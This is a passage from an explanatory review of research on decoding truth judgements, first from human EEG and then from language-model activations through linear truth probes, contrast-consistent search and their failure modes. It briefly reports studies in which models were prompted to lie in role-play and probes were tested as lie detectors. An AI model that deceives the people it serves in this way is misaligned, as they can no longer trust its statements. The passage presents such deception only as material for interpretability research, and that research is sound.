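It is also uncertain what the decoder detected. Nobody made a mistake on the known characters, so accepted translations were always correct and rejected ones always mismatched. The best time window was 330 to 530 milliseconds, which overlaps with the N400, so the decoder may have detected the brain's response to an unexpected word. The unknown characters avoid this problem, because the students did not know which translations were correct. But the best window for short translations was earlier, at 105 to 330 milliseconds, and the brain areas used included ones involved in movement and touch. A student who can only guess might decide to answer "no" before reading the translation.

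### Recent attempts

Results since 2023 are less impressive. *Decoding moral judgement from text* (Gherman and Zander, 2024), a pilot study, showed three people news videos about subjects such as immigration and sexism, followed by statements they were likely to agree or disagree with. The last word of each statement determined its meaning, as in "Gay people in Uganda deserve freedom" (or "prison"). The study discarded trials on which people gave an unexpected answer or were uncertain.

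Average accuracy was 50% using the EEG from 300 to 600 milliseconds after that word, and 57% using 400 to 1,000 milliseconds. Only one person's score was significantly above chance, at 65%. The same method separated morally charged words from neutral ones with 77 to 78% accuracy, so the recordings did carry some information. Gherman and Zander also mention another attempt to decode single moral judgements, using data from two earlier experiments, that did no better than chance. Agreeing with a moral statement isn't quite the same as judging a factual one true, and three people are too few for a firm conclusion. Still, the small differences in averaged EEG would lead one to expect accuracy this low.

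Arisoy, Mandal and Saxena (2022), in *Human Brains Can't Detect Fake News*, had already reported a different kind of failure, in which classifiers could not predict from EEG whether people were reading real or fake articles. However, the labels were the articles' actual truth values, and the readers themselves could hardly tell the articles apart. A decoder of the readers' judgements might have worked on the same recordings, although the simple consumer headset would also have made decoding harder.

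Other researchers have tried to predict belief without brain recordings. *Detecting Fake News Belief via Skin and Blood Flow Signals* (2025) tests classifiers that predict whether people believe a news item from their sweating and pulse, and *Truth and Trust* (2025) applies the same two signals to claims about the climate. If these signals do track belief, a brain decoder might be detecting arousal rather than belief, so it would need another control.

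No study from 2023 to 2026 appears to have predicted single judgements of truth in people whose data were not used to train the decoder, or with whole runs held out, on new topics, or with matched response times. Douglas's scores remain the highest for this task. Rerunning the same decoders with whole runs held out would take little work and would show how much, if at all, the scores drop.

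## How a truth direction is found in a language model

Researchers have tested probes for language models in ways that nobody has yet tested Douglas's brain decoders. Many models and sets of sentences are public, so one group can retrain another group's probe and try it on new topics or new kinds of sentence. Most of the argument has been about the effect of adding the word "not" to a sentence, which Fischler and colleagues tested with EEG in 1983.

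### From statements to a direction

The supervised way to find a truth direction, along which true and false statements separate, has four steps:

1. Write statements with known truth values. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used simple templates, as in "The city of Baghdad is in China", and wrote one true and one false sentence for each large city. They picked the false countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true sentences. Otherwise, a probe could do well by learning that sentences ending in "China" are usually true.
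2. Feed the statements to the model one at a time and record the activations at the last token, usually the full stop. When Marks and Tegmark used the last word instead, the activations sometimes grouped sentences by that word, whether they were true or false. An alternative, which Bajwa and Poesio (2026) describe in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, is to score every token and average the scores.
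3. Choose a layer. A common rule is to divide the variance between the true and false groups by the variance within them, and take the layer with the highest ratio. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, chose layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B in this way. (Llama is a family of open models from Meta, and "8B" means 8 billion weights.)
4. Fit a direction to most of the statements, then test it on the rest or on a different set.

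Many researchers fit the direction by logistic regression, which turns the probe's score into a probability:

*P*(true) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−score))

A score of 0 gives 50% and a score of 2 gives 88%. Training fits these probabilities to the labels.

A simpler method needs no training. The researcher averages the activations of the true statements (*μ*⁺) and of the false ones (*μ*⁻), and subtracts:

*θ* = *μ*⁺ − *μ*⁻

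A new statement with activations *x* then gets the score *θ* · *x*, with the entries of *θ* as the weights. There is also a corrected form, which allows for activations that vary together for reasons other than truth:

score = *θ*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *x*

Σ is the covariance matrix, which measures how much each activation varies within the true and false groups and how closely each pair of activations rises and falls together.

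Suppose a model has only two activations, with the invented values below.

| Statement | Truth value | Activations | Simple score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | (7, 4) | 14 | 11 |
| Bhopal is in India | True | (3, 2) | 6 | 3 |
| Paris is in Japan | False | (5, 5) | 10 | −5 |
| Bhopal is in Chile | False | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 |

The true statements average (5, 3) and the false ones (3, 3), so *θ* = (2, 0) and the simple score is twice the first activation. The midpoint of the two averages, (4, 3), gives a threshold of 8. This threshold misclassifies two of the four statements, because "Paris is in Japan" scores 10, above the threshold, and "Bhopal is in India" scores 6, below it. Both activations are higher for Paris, perhaps because it is more famous, and the choice of city affects the score more than truth does.

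Within the two groups, the first activation has a variance of 4, the second has a variance of 2.5, and their covariance is 3. Multiplying *θ* by the inverse of their covariance matrix gives (5, −6), so the corrected score is five times the first activation minus six times the second. The threshold becomes 5 × 4 − 6 × 3 = 2, and all four statements fall on the correct side of it. The second activation serves as a measure of fame, so subtracting it removes most of fame's influence on the score.

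The correction helps only if the activations vary together in new data as they did in the original data. Marks and Tegmark therefore used it when they tested a probe on the dataset it came from, and used the simple direction when they tested it on another. They also proved that logistic regression finds the corrected direction if the activations for true and false statements follow normal distributions with the same covariance. The simple direction is still useful for experiments that push a model's activations along it, because it shows how the activations differ on average between true and false statements.

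In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a probe with thousands of weights would find a truth direction even in an untrained model. They replaced the trained weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones. On unseen statements about animals, four kinds of probe then had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that training a model to predict text produces a truth direction because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model that detects an error early in a text can therefore predict the rest better. They trained a one-layer model on artificial data with this property. It memorised individual facts within a few training steps, and much later began to separate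 true statements from false ones along a line.

### Probes that fail on "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained one of the first truth probes for language models. It was a small neural network rather than a linear probe, with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, according to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025). They applied it to two models with about 7 billion weights each, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, at five layers ranging from the 16th to the 32nd. To check that the probe had not just learned about particular topics, they trained it on five and tested it on a sixth. Accuracy was high, and they concluded that the models' internal states distinguish true statements from false ones.

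However, all of their training statements were affirmative. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) inserted "not" into statements of the same kind, which reverses their truth values, and the probe no longer worked. They concluded that it had learned a feature that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences but not in general.

One such feature could be how well the words fit together, which the N400 reflected in the robin sentences. Testing on a held-out topic doesn't reveal this problem, because fit predicts truth in affirmative sentences about any topic.

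Marks and Tegmark responded with a larger set of tests on the 7B, 13B and 70B Llama-2 models. Their statements included locations of cities, translations of Spanish words, and comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They also wrote negated versions of the city and translation statements, and "smaller than" versions of the comparisons.

Some probes transferred well to other topics. In the two larger models, those trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations, regardless of the fitting method. Numbers and Spanish vocabulary have little in common, so a feature specific to one topic can't explain this. The difference of means did worse than logistic regression in the 7B model, but about as well in the larger ones.

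Transfer between statements and their opposites was less reliable. In the 13B model, true and false statements about cities separated along one direction, and their negations separated along another at right angles to it. "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions in the 13B model but along a shared direction in the 70B model. Marks and Tegmark suggested that the models represent both truth and something like "close association", as between "Beijing" and "China". If so, training on statements together with their opposites should help, because association predicts truth in one half of the data and falsehood in the other. This training did improve average accuracy on the other datasets.

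### Two directions

Bürger and colleagues turned this idea into an equation. They approximated a statement's activations as

*a* = *M* + *τG* + *τpP*

where *M* is the average for the topic, *τ* is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. *G* is a general truth direction. Along *P*, true and false statements swap ends when they are negated. *P* therefore groups "A robin is a bird" with "A robin is not a bird", just as the N400 does.

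Subtracting the false activations from the true ones gives 2(*G* + *P*) for affirmative statements and 2(*G* − *P*) for negated ones. A difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative statements therefore uses the direction *G* + *P*. Along that direction, the gap between true and false negated statements is

2(*G* + *P*) · (*G* − *P*) = 2(|*G*|² − |*P*|²)

If *G* is longer than *P*, the probe also works on negated statements. If they are equally long, it does no better than chance on them, and if *P* is longer, it classifies true negated statements as false. The equation accounts for opposite, perpendicular and shared directions with two quantities.

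To estimate *G* and *P*, Bürger and colleagues used statements on six topics, from 164 statements about the classes of animals to 1,496 about cities, along with a negated version of each. When they trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, *G* classified both affirmative and negated statements well. *P* also classified affirmative statements well but got nearly all the negated ones wrong. They found the same structure in Google's Gemma-7B and in LLaMA2-13B.

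A classifier that uses *G* and a separate direction for whether a statement is negated was 93.9% accurate on unseen topics. Ordinary logistic regression trained on the same mixture of statements reached 94.5%, so the training mixture seems to affect accuracy on new topics more than the choice of method does.

The new classifier had a clearer advantage on lies. Bürger and colleagues gave LLaMA3-8B 26 role-play scenarios, such as playing an estate agent selling a house with termites. Each scenario had one version with a reason to lie and one without. The first author sorted the model's 208 replies by hand and found 104 that were either clear lies or clearly truthful. The classifier labelled 95% of these 104 correctly, compared with 79% for logistic regression.

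These results differ between versions of the paper. Bürger and colleagues report 94% for both simple statements and role-play replies in the final abstract, but 95% for simple statements and 82% for role-play replies in the abstract for their conference poster. Even if 94% is the right figure for the 104 role-play replies, its 95% confidence interval is roughly 88% to 97%, and the real uncertainty is larger because several replies came from each scenario.

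### Layers and larger models

Bürger's analysis of LLaMA3-8B used a single layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of Bürger's model. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities separated true from false almost perfectly on unseen statements of the same kind. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they nearly always ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

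The relative sizes of *G* and *P* explain the change. At layer 7, *P* accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and *G* for about 10%. At layer 12, the one Bürger chose, each accounted for about 33%. After that, *G* became dominant as *P*'s share shrank. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar sequence in Llama-2-13B, where the directions for statements about cities and for their negations were opposite at first, then at right angles, and finally aligned.

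This resembles Fischler's explanation of the EEG results, in which a reader first considers "A robin is a tree" and only later applies the "not". The resemblance is loose, since layers are not moments in time and a model could combine the words in many ways. But in both cases, a decoder that uses an early stage of processing can end up measuring how well the words fit together instead of whether the sentence is true.

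Bao and colleagues found that how well a probe transfers also depends on the model's size. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions in eight models. The probes transferred on none of the topics in the two versions of Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the version of Llama-3.1-70B trained to follow instructions. In the more capable models, the type of probe made little difference. Bao and colleagues therefore argue that Levinstein and Herrmann were wrong to blame the probe, and that the weaker models have no consistent truth direction.

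The trend is plausible, but Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a nearly useless probe could pass. They also used only one layer per model. Their rule for choosing that layer gave little guidance in Llama-2-7B, where the separation between true and false statements peaked clearly for only one topic. Poulis and colleagues found that transfer within Llama-3.1-8B depends on the layer, so some of the apparent failures might disappear at a deeper layer of the same model. These experiments also leave open what happens in today's strongest models, because none tested a model with more than 70 billion weights.

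### What the wording gives away

A probe's score means little if a classifier can match it using only the words of the statements. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checked for this in Marks and Tegmark's experiments by training classifiers on short sequences of letters and words, without any language model. Within most of the datasets, this baseline was close to chance, but it reached 0.99 on "larger than" statements and 0.97 on "smaller than" statements.

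The number statements use 45 numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, so a sentence beginning "Ninety-eight is larger than" is true for 43 of the 44 possible endings. A classifier can label nearly all of the statements correctly by learning which number words usually make a sentence true in each position. A high score for a probe trained and tested on these statements is therefore very weak evidence that the model represents truth.

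Testing whether a probe transfers to other statements is better, because the baseline has to transfer too. The table shows the accuracy of the baseline and of Marks and Tegmark's difference-of-means probes. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50.

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording only | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
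| Cities, with and without "not" | Spanish translations with "not" | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities without "not" | Cities with "not" | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The first two rows are strong evidence that the probes use something the model has learned. In the first row, the probes close 94% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. But the baseline has no information about Spanish, so probes could beat it even if the model had no representation of truth and had learned only which English word usually goes with "uno".

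In the last row, the 13B probe's accuracy of 0.07 is far worse than guessing, and reversing every answer would make it 93% accurate. The baseline is wrong every time because the number words that made a "larger than" sentence true make a "smaller than" sentence false. The 13B probe fails in almost the same way, so it may have learned little more than the sizes and positions of the numbers. The 70B probe does not show this reversal, but it is barely more accurate than guessing.

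Neither kind of comparison contains "not", so a direction that flips with negation can't be the cause of this failure. Bürger and colleagues found that number comparisons in LLaMA3-8B separated along *G* but not along *P*. Other features that correlate with truth in one dataset and with falsehood in another can evidently cause the same failure, and researchers may not think to test for all of them.

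In the third row, the 70B probe did much worse than the 13B one, so a larger model does not always solve the problem. Bao's success with Llama-3.1-70B could reflect the newer model or a better choice of layer. The row is also a flawed test of negation, because the negated set repeats every pairing of city and country from the training set with the opposite label. A classifier that has memorised the pairings will get them wrong, which Garg gives as the reason the baseline fell below chance. Negated statements about cities absent from the training data would be a better test.

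### "And", "or" and counting

If a direction tracks truth, it should also separate true from false statements that combine several facts. Marks and Tegmark joined pairs of statements with "and" or "or". For "and", they made each part true with a probability of 1/√2, or about 71%, so that half of the combined statements were true. If each part had been true with a probability of 50%, only a quarter of the combined statements would have been true, and a probe could have scored 75% by always answering "false".

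Bürger's classifier, trained only on simple affirmative and negated statements, was 75.1% accurate on a mixture of "and" and "or" statements, compared with 70.2% for logistic regression. Bürger's classifier was much more accurate on new topics. Bao and colleagues also found that transfer to both kinds of statement was better than chance in Llama-3.1-8B, though results for "or" were weaker on three of the six topics. They suggest that "or" is harder for the model to interpret.

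Poulis and colleagues varied the number of steps needed to check a statement. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on single facts about cities transferred well to negated statements and to pairs joined by "and". They also transferred to statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", which a reader can check without really counting. The probes performed worse once the list had three or more cities.

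On five-city lists, a probe trained on two-city lists had an AUROC of only 0.57, while one trained on five-city lists reached 0.82. So the activations contained information about whether the longer statements were true, but along a different direction. Longer lists also make longer sentences, so Poulis and colleagues could not rule out that sentence length contributed to the drop.

A probe trained on sums with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", was similarly limited. It had a mean AUROC of 0.96 on the simple factual statements but did much worse on sums with two or three operations. Bae similarly found that a truth direction fitted to arithmetic worked for single-step puzzles but did poorly on longer ones. The model may not have computed the answer by the time it processed the full stop. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the model's own answers, so their experiment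 can't show whether the model could identify which of the harder sums were right.

Asking the model to judge a statement also changes the direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the new direction for simple facts was almost at right angles to the old one. Probes trained on arithmetic also transferred better to simple facts, with a mean AUROC of 1.0 for the one-operation probe and 0.96 for the two-operation probe. Wiswede and colleagues likewise found that people's EEG depended on whether their task called for judging truth. But probes separated simple true and false statements almost perfectly even without the question, whereas the EEG of people whose task did not call for judging truth showed no sign that they had done so.

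Training a probe on more varied data can make it less dependent on a particular kind of sentence. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) used more than 40 datasets and found that adding variety improved transfer much more than adding examples. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), however, tested several probes, including a version of Azaria and Mitchell's, on altered statements and concluded that the models' representations of truth depend on superficial resemblance.

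## True, likely or widely believed: what a truth direction tracks

A probe that handles negation may still track something other than truth. In ordinary test sets, true statements also tend to use likely words, match common opinion and the view of whoever is speaking in the text, and fit what the prompt asks for. For each of these properties, the table gives a statement that separates it from truth.

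| Property | Separating statement | Truth value | Why it separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable wording | The city of Paris is not in France | False | "France" is a likely word here |
| Common opinion | Bats are blind | False | Many people believe it |
| The speaker's view | "The Sun is a planet", said by a pupil who misremembers a lesson | False | The pupil believes it |
| Agreement with the prompt | "The Sun is a star", after an instruction to say only false things | True | It breaks the instruction |

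### Likely but false

Besides truth, the most obvious thing a truth direction could track is likelihood, because language models learn by predicting words. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between whether a statement was true and the probability Llama-2-70B gave it. The correlation was 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for Spanish translations, but −0.63 and −0.89 for the versions with "not". The model gives "France" the highest probability of any country even after "The city of Paris is not in".

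Garg's wording-only classifiers can't rule out that a truth direction tracks likelihood, because they lack the information that makes "France" more likely than "Chile" after "Paris is in".

Marks and Tegmark therefore made a set of 10,000 texts that differ in likelihood but are not factual claims. A language model wrote each text, and the final token was either the most likely or the 100th most likely. For example, one likely text is a market report ending in "outlook for", and one unlikely text is a programmer's question ending in "I have installed python 3.7 together".

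Probes trained on these texts did well on Spanish translations, but worse than chance on some sets where the likelier statements tended to be false. Marks and Tegmark conclude that the models represent something about truth beyond the plausibility of the text. The result shows that probes for likelihood don't reliably track truth, but probes trained on truth could still be using likelihood. The transfer results are better evidence against this. Probes trained on statements about cities, with and without "not", correctly classified nearly all the negated Spanish translations, most of which a probe that relied on likelihood would have got wrong.

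It is harder to rule out that a truth direction tracks common opinion. Marks and Tegmark chose simple, uncontroversial statements, and they acknowledge that they therefore can't distinguish truth from what people commonly believe.

### Contrast-consistent search

Labels can bring common opinion into a probe, because people write them. If everyone labelling the data thinks that bats are blind, a supervised probe learns to call that true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that needs no truth labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true:

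1. Turn each yes/no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the model's activations for both.
2. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise the most obvious difference within a pair would be its last word.
3. Fit a linear probe that gives each text a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No".

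The probe's weights are those that minimise this loss, averaged over all the questions:

loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises pairs whose lower probability is high.

If the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2, the loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The loss would be 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 if both probabilities were 0.5, and 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45 if both were 0.9. To answer the question, the method averages *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻. In the first case the average is 0.85, so the answer is "yes".

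The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", because probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same loss as 0.1 and 0.9. Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, so no score could fall below 50%. They also suggested using statements joined with "and" to determine which end means "true" without labels.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and reading comprehension. Excluding one model that had trained on most of these datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Choosing the answer to which the model assigned the higher probability, after correcting for bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%, so CCS missed much of what a linear probe could extract from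 the activations.

Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before each new one. This had little effect on most models' accuracy, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so in that model, at least, the direction did not simply follow the prompt.

### Any feature can satisfy the loss

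Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes/no feature of the questions can reduce the loss to zero, even one unrelated to truth, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. A probe could give "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 when the number is even, and the reverse when it is odd. "Are cats mammals?" has 14 letters, so the probe's answer is "yes" and the loss is (1 − 1)² + 0² = 0. "Is the Sun a star?" has 13, so the probe's answer is "no", which is wrong, but the loss is still zero.

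They also proved that, for any probe and any set of answers, another probe gives those answers with the same loss. Subtracting both of a question's probabilities from one changes its answer. The proof requires a small correction to the loss, because the original loss favours low probabilities. For example, the original gives 0.05 for the pair 0.9 and 0.2, but only 0.02 for 0.1 and 0.8.

Neither proof shows that CCS will find such a feature in practice. A linear probe can detect a feature only if it is readable along some direction, and the number of letters in a question probably isn't. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights.

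In one experiment, researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about whether film reviews were positive. CCS often learned to detect which word they had added. So did two other methods that use no labels, clustering and principal component analysis (which finds the direction of greatest variation). Those two methods classified the reviews no better than chance.

A more realistic experiment used an opinion as the distraction. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews, and after each review it added, at random, either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". All three methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict whether the review was positive. The review's true label was still readable, since logistic regression with labels worked well in all of these experiments.

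Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may not have represented Alice's opinion. Each text ended with a proposed answer, "positive" or "negative", so a probe could have checked whether that word matched the one used earlier for Alice's opinion. Another of their experiments avoids this problem. Alice answered example questions about the topics of texts correctly, except when the topic was a company, because of a dislike of capitalism. Alice gave no opinion on the final question. When the topic was a company, nearly half of the CCS probes still predicted the wrong answer Alice would have given, although they differed from the other half only in their random starting weights. The other two methods mostly gave the correct answer.

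Burns defended CCS in 2022 by arguing that few features in a model behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues think there are many, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Nobody has counted these features, but the experiment with Alice suggests that even a character invented for one prompt can produce one.

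*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes grouping similar activations into clusters and normalising each cluster separately. If "Banana" texts form one cluster and "Shed" texts another, the normalisation removes the difference between them. The method should reduce the influence of irrelevant words, but it can't be used to tell whether a remaining direction represents the model's view or a character's.

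The consistency requirement may also contribute little to CCS's success. Farquhar and colleagues cite a calculation from Burns's results showing that principal component analysis, which ignores consistency, was about 97 to 98% as effective as CCS. Most of CCS's success may therefore come from comparing two texts that differ only in their answer.

Another of their experiments used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. With a plain prompt, the methods that use no labels were inaccurate on Chinchilla. Accuracy improved when the prompt included instructions to avoid common myths, whether or not it also attributed the answers to a professor. The directions these methods find therefore depend partly on the standard of truth that the prompt suggests.

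### What the preceding text changes

Some sensitivity to context is desirable. "The children are wet" has no definite truth value until a reader knows which children it is about. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) put premises such as "Four children are playing in some water" before such statements and measured how much the probes' probabilities changed. The probes generally responded to relevant premises, but they often also responded to unrelated sentences or random characters, which should have made no difference.

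Schouten and colleagues also ask how a probe should handle a false premise. Suppose a text asserts that New York is in the southern hemisphere and then that its shortest days are in June. A probe that tracks truth according to the text should rate the second statement as more likely because of the first, but a probe that reflects the model's own estimate of whether the premise is true should not. No probe can meet both standards, and calling it a "truth" probe doesn't specify which one it should meet.

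In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured how context changes the truth direction. They told four models, each with 3 to 12 billion weights, to support or refute statements, with and without a relevant passage. For each statement, they subtracted the activations for the false response from those for the true one. They then measured the angle between the vector obtained with the passage and the one obtained without it.

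The angle was close to 90 degrees in the early layers and fell sharply in the middle ones. It was smallest around layer 15 in the two larger models and between layers 20 and 25 in the smaller ones, then either levelled off or rose again. Passages that contradicted what a model had learned in training turned the vector further than passages that agreed with it. Context usually lengthened the vector in the Llama model, so the two responses were further apart, but results in the other models were mixed.

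Irrelevant text also turned the vector. In the final layer of the Llama model, passages that contradicted the model's knowledge turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than random or mismatched text did. But when the real passage agreed with the model's knowledge, mismatched passages turned the vector about 10 degrees further than the real passage did.

These measurements would have been the same if the statements had been labelled true or false at random. Swapping the two labels for a statement reverses both its vector with context and its vector without, but doesn't change their lengths or the angle between them. The experiment shows how context changes the difference between supporting and refuting a statement, which may not be the difference between truth and falsehood.

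*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how a prompt affects truth probes. The researchers put true and false statements after the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", and counted the true statements as lies because they went against what the user expected. With this labelling, a probe that tracked literal truth would have an AUROC of 0, and one that tracked agreement with the prompt would have 1.0. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored about 0.55, close to the chance level of 0.5, so the one-sentence instruction removed nearly all of the separation between true and false.

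### Fictional and unfamiliar statements

The ordinary statements in that study were definitional, empirical, logical, ethical or fictional. One fictional statement was "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", which is correct in Tolkien's story although Frodo never existed. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one type transferred well to the others. A probe trained on facts such as the boiling point of water could therefore distinguish correct claims about novels from incorrect ones.

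The direction may track what is correct in the setting a statement is about, whether that is the real world or a story. Likelihood could also explain the result, because people often repeat the plots of famous stories in writing. The scores don't show how the probe treats fiction compared with fact, since it could rank correct claims about Frodo above incorrect ones while classifying all of them as false. A better test would compare the probe's score for "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" with its scores for facts and falsehoods about the real world.

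There is much less evidence about unfamiliar statements. Marks and Tegmark chose facts that their models were very likely to have learned, such as the locations of cities with more than 500,000 people. A probe still gives a score to a sentence about an invented word, such as "A monishna is a star". A score near the middle might mean that the model has no information, that it has conflicting information, or that the probe does not work on such sentences. The fMRI researchers addressed a similar ambiguity by asking volunteers how certain they were. For models, Poulis and colleagues mention a proposal by Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) to use probes with more than two classes.

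### One direction or many

The transfer between facts and fiction suggests that at least part of the representation is shared, but other researchers have found nearly unrelated directions for different tasks. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven question sets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. They compared the probes' weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Most pairs in their main model were below 0.5. Probes trained on one general-knowledge set worked on the others, but those for biology and mathematics generally did not transfer. Azizian and colleagues report that Orgad and colleagues (2024) found the same failure across a wide range of question sets.

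*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) compared directions for school science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA in five models. No pair had a similarity above 0.31, and most were within 0.17 of zero.

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in what the probes predict. In these studies of question answering, the probes predict whether the model's own answer is correct, whereas Marks and Tegmark's probes predict whether a statement in the text is true. A model could represent the two differently.

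The angle between two probes can also be misleading. Suppose one probe has weights (1, 1) and another (1, −1), so their cosine similarity is 0. If the first activation has a variance of 25, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the probes' scores have a correlation of (25 − 1)/(25 + 1) = 0.92. The probes are at right angles but usually agree, because the activation they weight differently varies much less than the one they weight the same. Ying and colleagues argue that the variance of real activations is similarly concentrated, with fewer than 100 effective dimensions in a space of 8,192.

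They therefore used a similarity measure that accounts for variation in the test data, as in this example. It explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The 98% figure is less surprising given that the new measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The probe trained for that data was nearly perfect, so any probe that agreed with it had to do well too. The measure shows why low cosine similarity is weak evidence of separate directions, but it can't explain away the failed transfers that Azizian and colleagues observed.

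Ying and colleagues suggest that such failures occur because a model has some truth directions that work for nearly everything, others that work for several subjects, and others that work for only one. A probe trained on one subject may learn a mixture of these and transfer poorly, even though a more general direction exists. To find the general directions, they trained a probe on all their datasets together, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this several times. The first direction was between 85% and 100% accurate on every dataset. After removing the shared directions, they trained new probes on single datasets. These were accurate on their own dataset but close to chance on the others.

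Another way to improve transfer is to restrict which directions a probe can use. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, start from the view that a model produces text by simulating a speaker. They had a small Llama model play deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a fact checker. In a separate set, it played flatterers and critics. Probes that used only the three main directions of variation among these characters transferred better between most datasets than probes that used all the activations. However, some did worse on the dataset they were trained on, and the test sets for flattery had only 22 to 40 examples each.

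A probe can succeed on many datasets even if the model has no general truth direction. Suppose a model represented the truth of geographical statements only in its first activation and the truth of arithmetical statements only in its second, with the other activation at zero. A probe with weights (1, 1) would classify both kinds of statement perfectly, even though the model represented their truth separately. Ying and colleagues accept that their general directions may be combinations of this kind.

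Leaving a whole subject out of training tests whether a truth direction works on new subjects. The probe that Ying and colleagues trained on everything doesn't provide this test, because its training data included examples of every subject it was tested on. When Azizian and colleagues trained on six of their question sets and tested on the seventh, performance dropped substantially. Even the best weighted combination of the six other probes did worse than a probe trained on the seventh set. But the study that trained on more than 40 datasets found that greater variety improved transfer to new tasks, so six sets may have been too few. There is therefore strong evidence that related subjects share directions, but still only weak evidence for a direction that would work on an entirely new subject.

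## Does a model know more than it says?

A probe that works on only one topic could still be useful if it caught errors that the model's output doesn't reveal. Many researchers claim that probes can do this because a model's activations contain information, missing from its output, about whether an answer is correct. This information is often called hidden knowledge. The claim is about ordinary mistakes rather than deliberate falsehoods.

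### What counts as output

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Sydney". The output offers several kinds of evidence about whether this is right:

- **The visible text.** Some features of a question and answer predict errors without any knowledge of geography, such as an obscure subject or a reply that breaks off.
- **The probabilities.** If the model gave "Sydney" 45% and "Canberra" 40%, the close race suggests a mistake.
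- **The verdict when asked.** A second prompt can ask the model whether "Sydney" is correct. Researchers write the probability of the reply "True" as P(True).

If P(True) for "Sydney" is only 20%, a probe that flags the answer as wrong hasn't found hidden knowledge. To show hidden knowledge, a probe therefore has to outperform all of these baselines.

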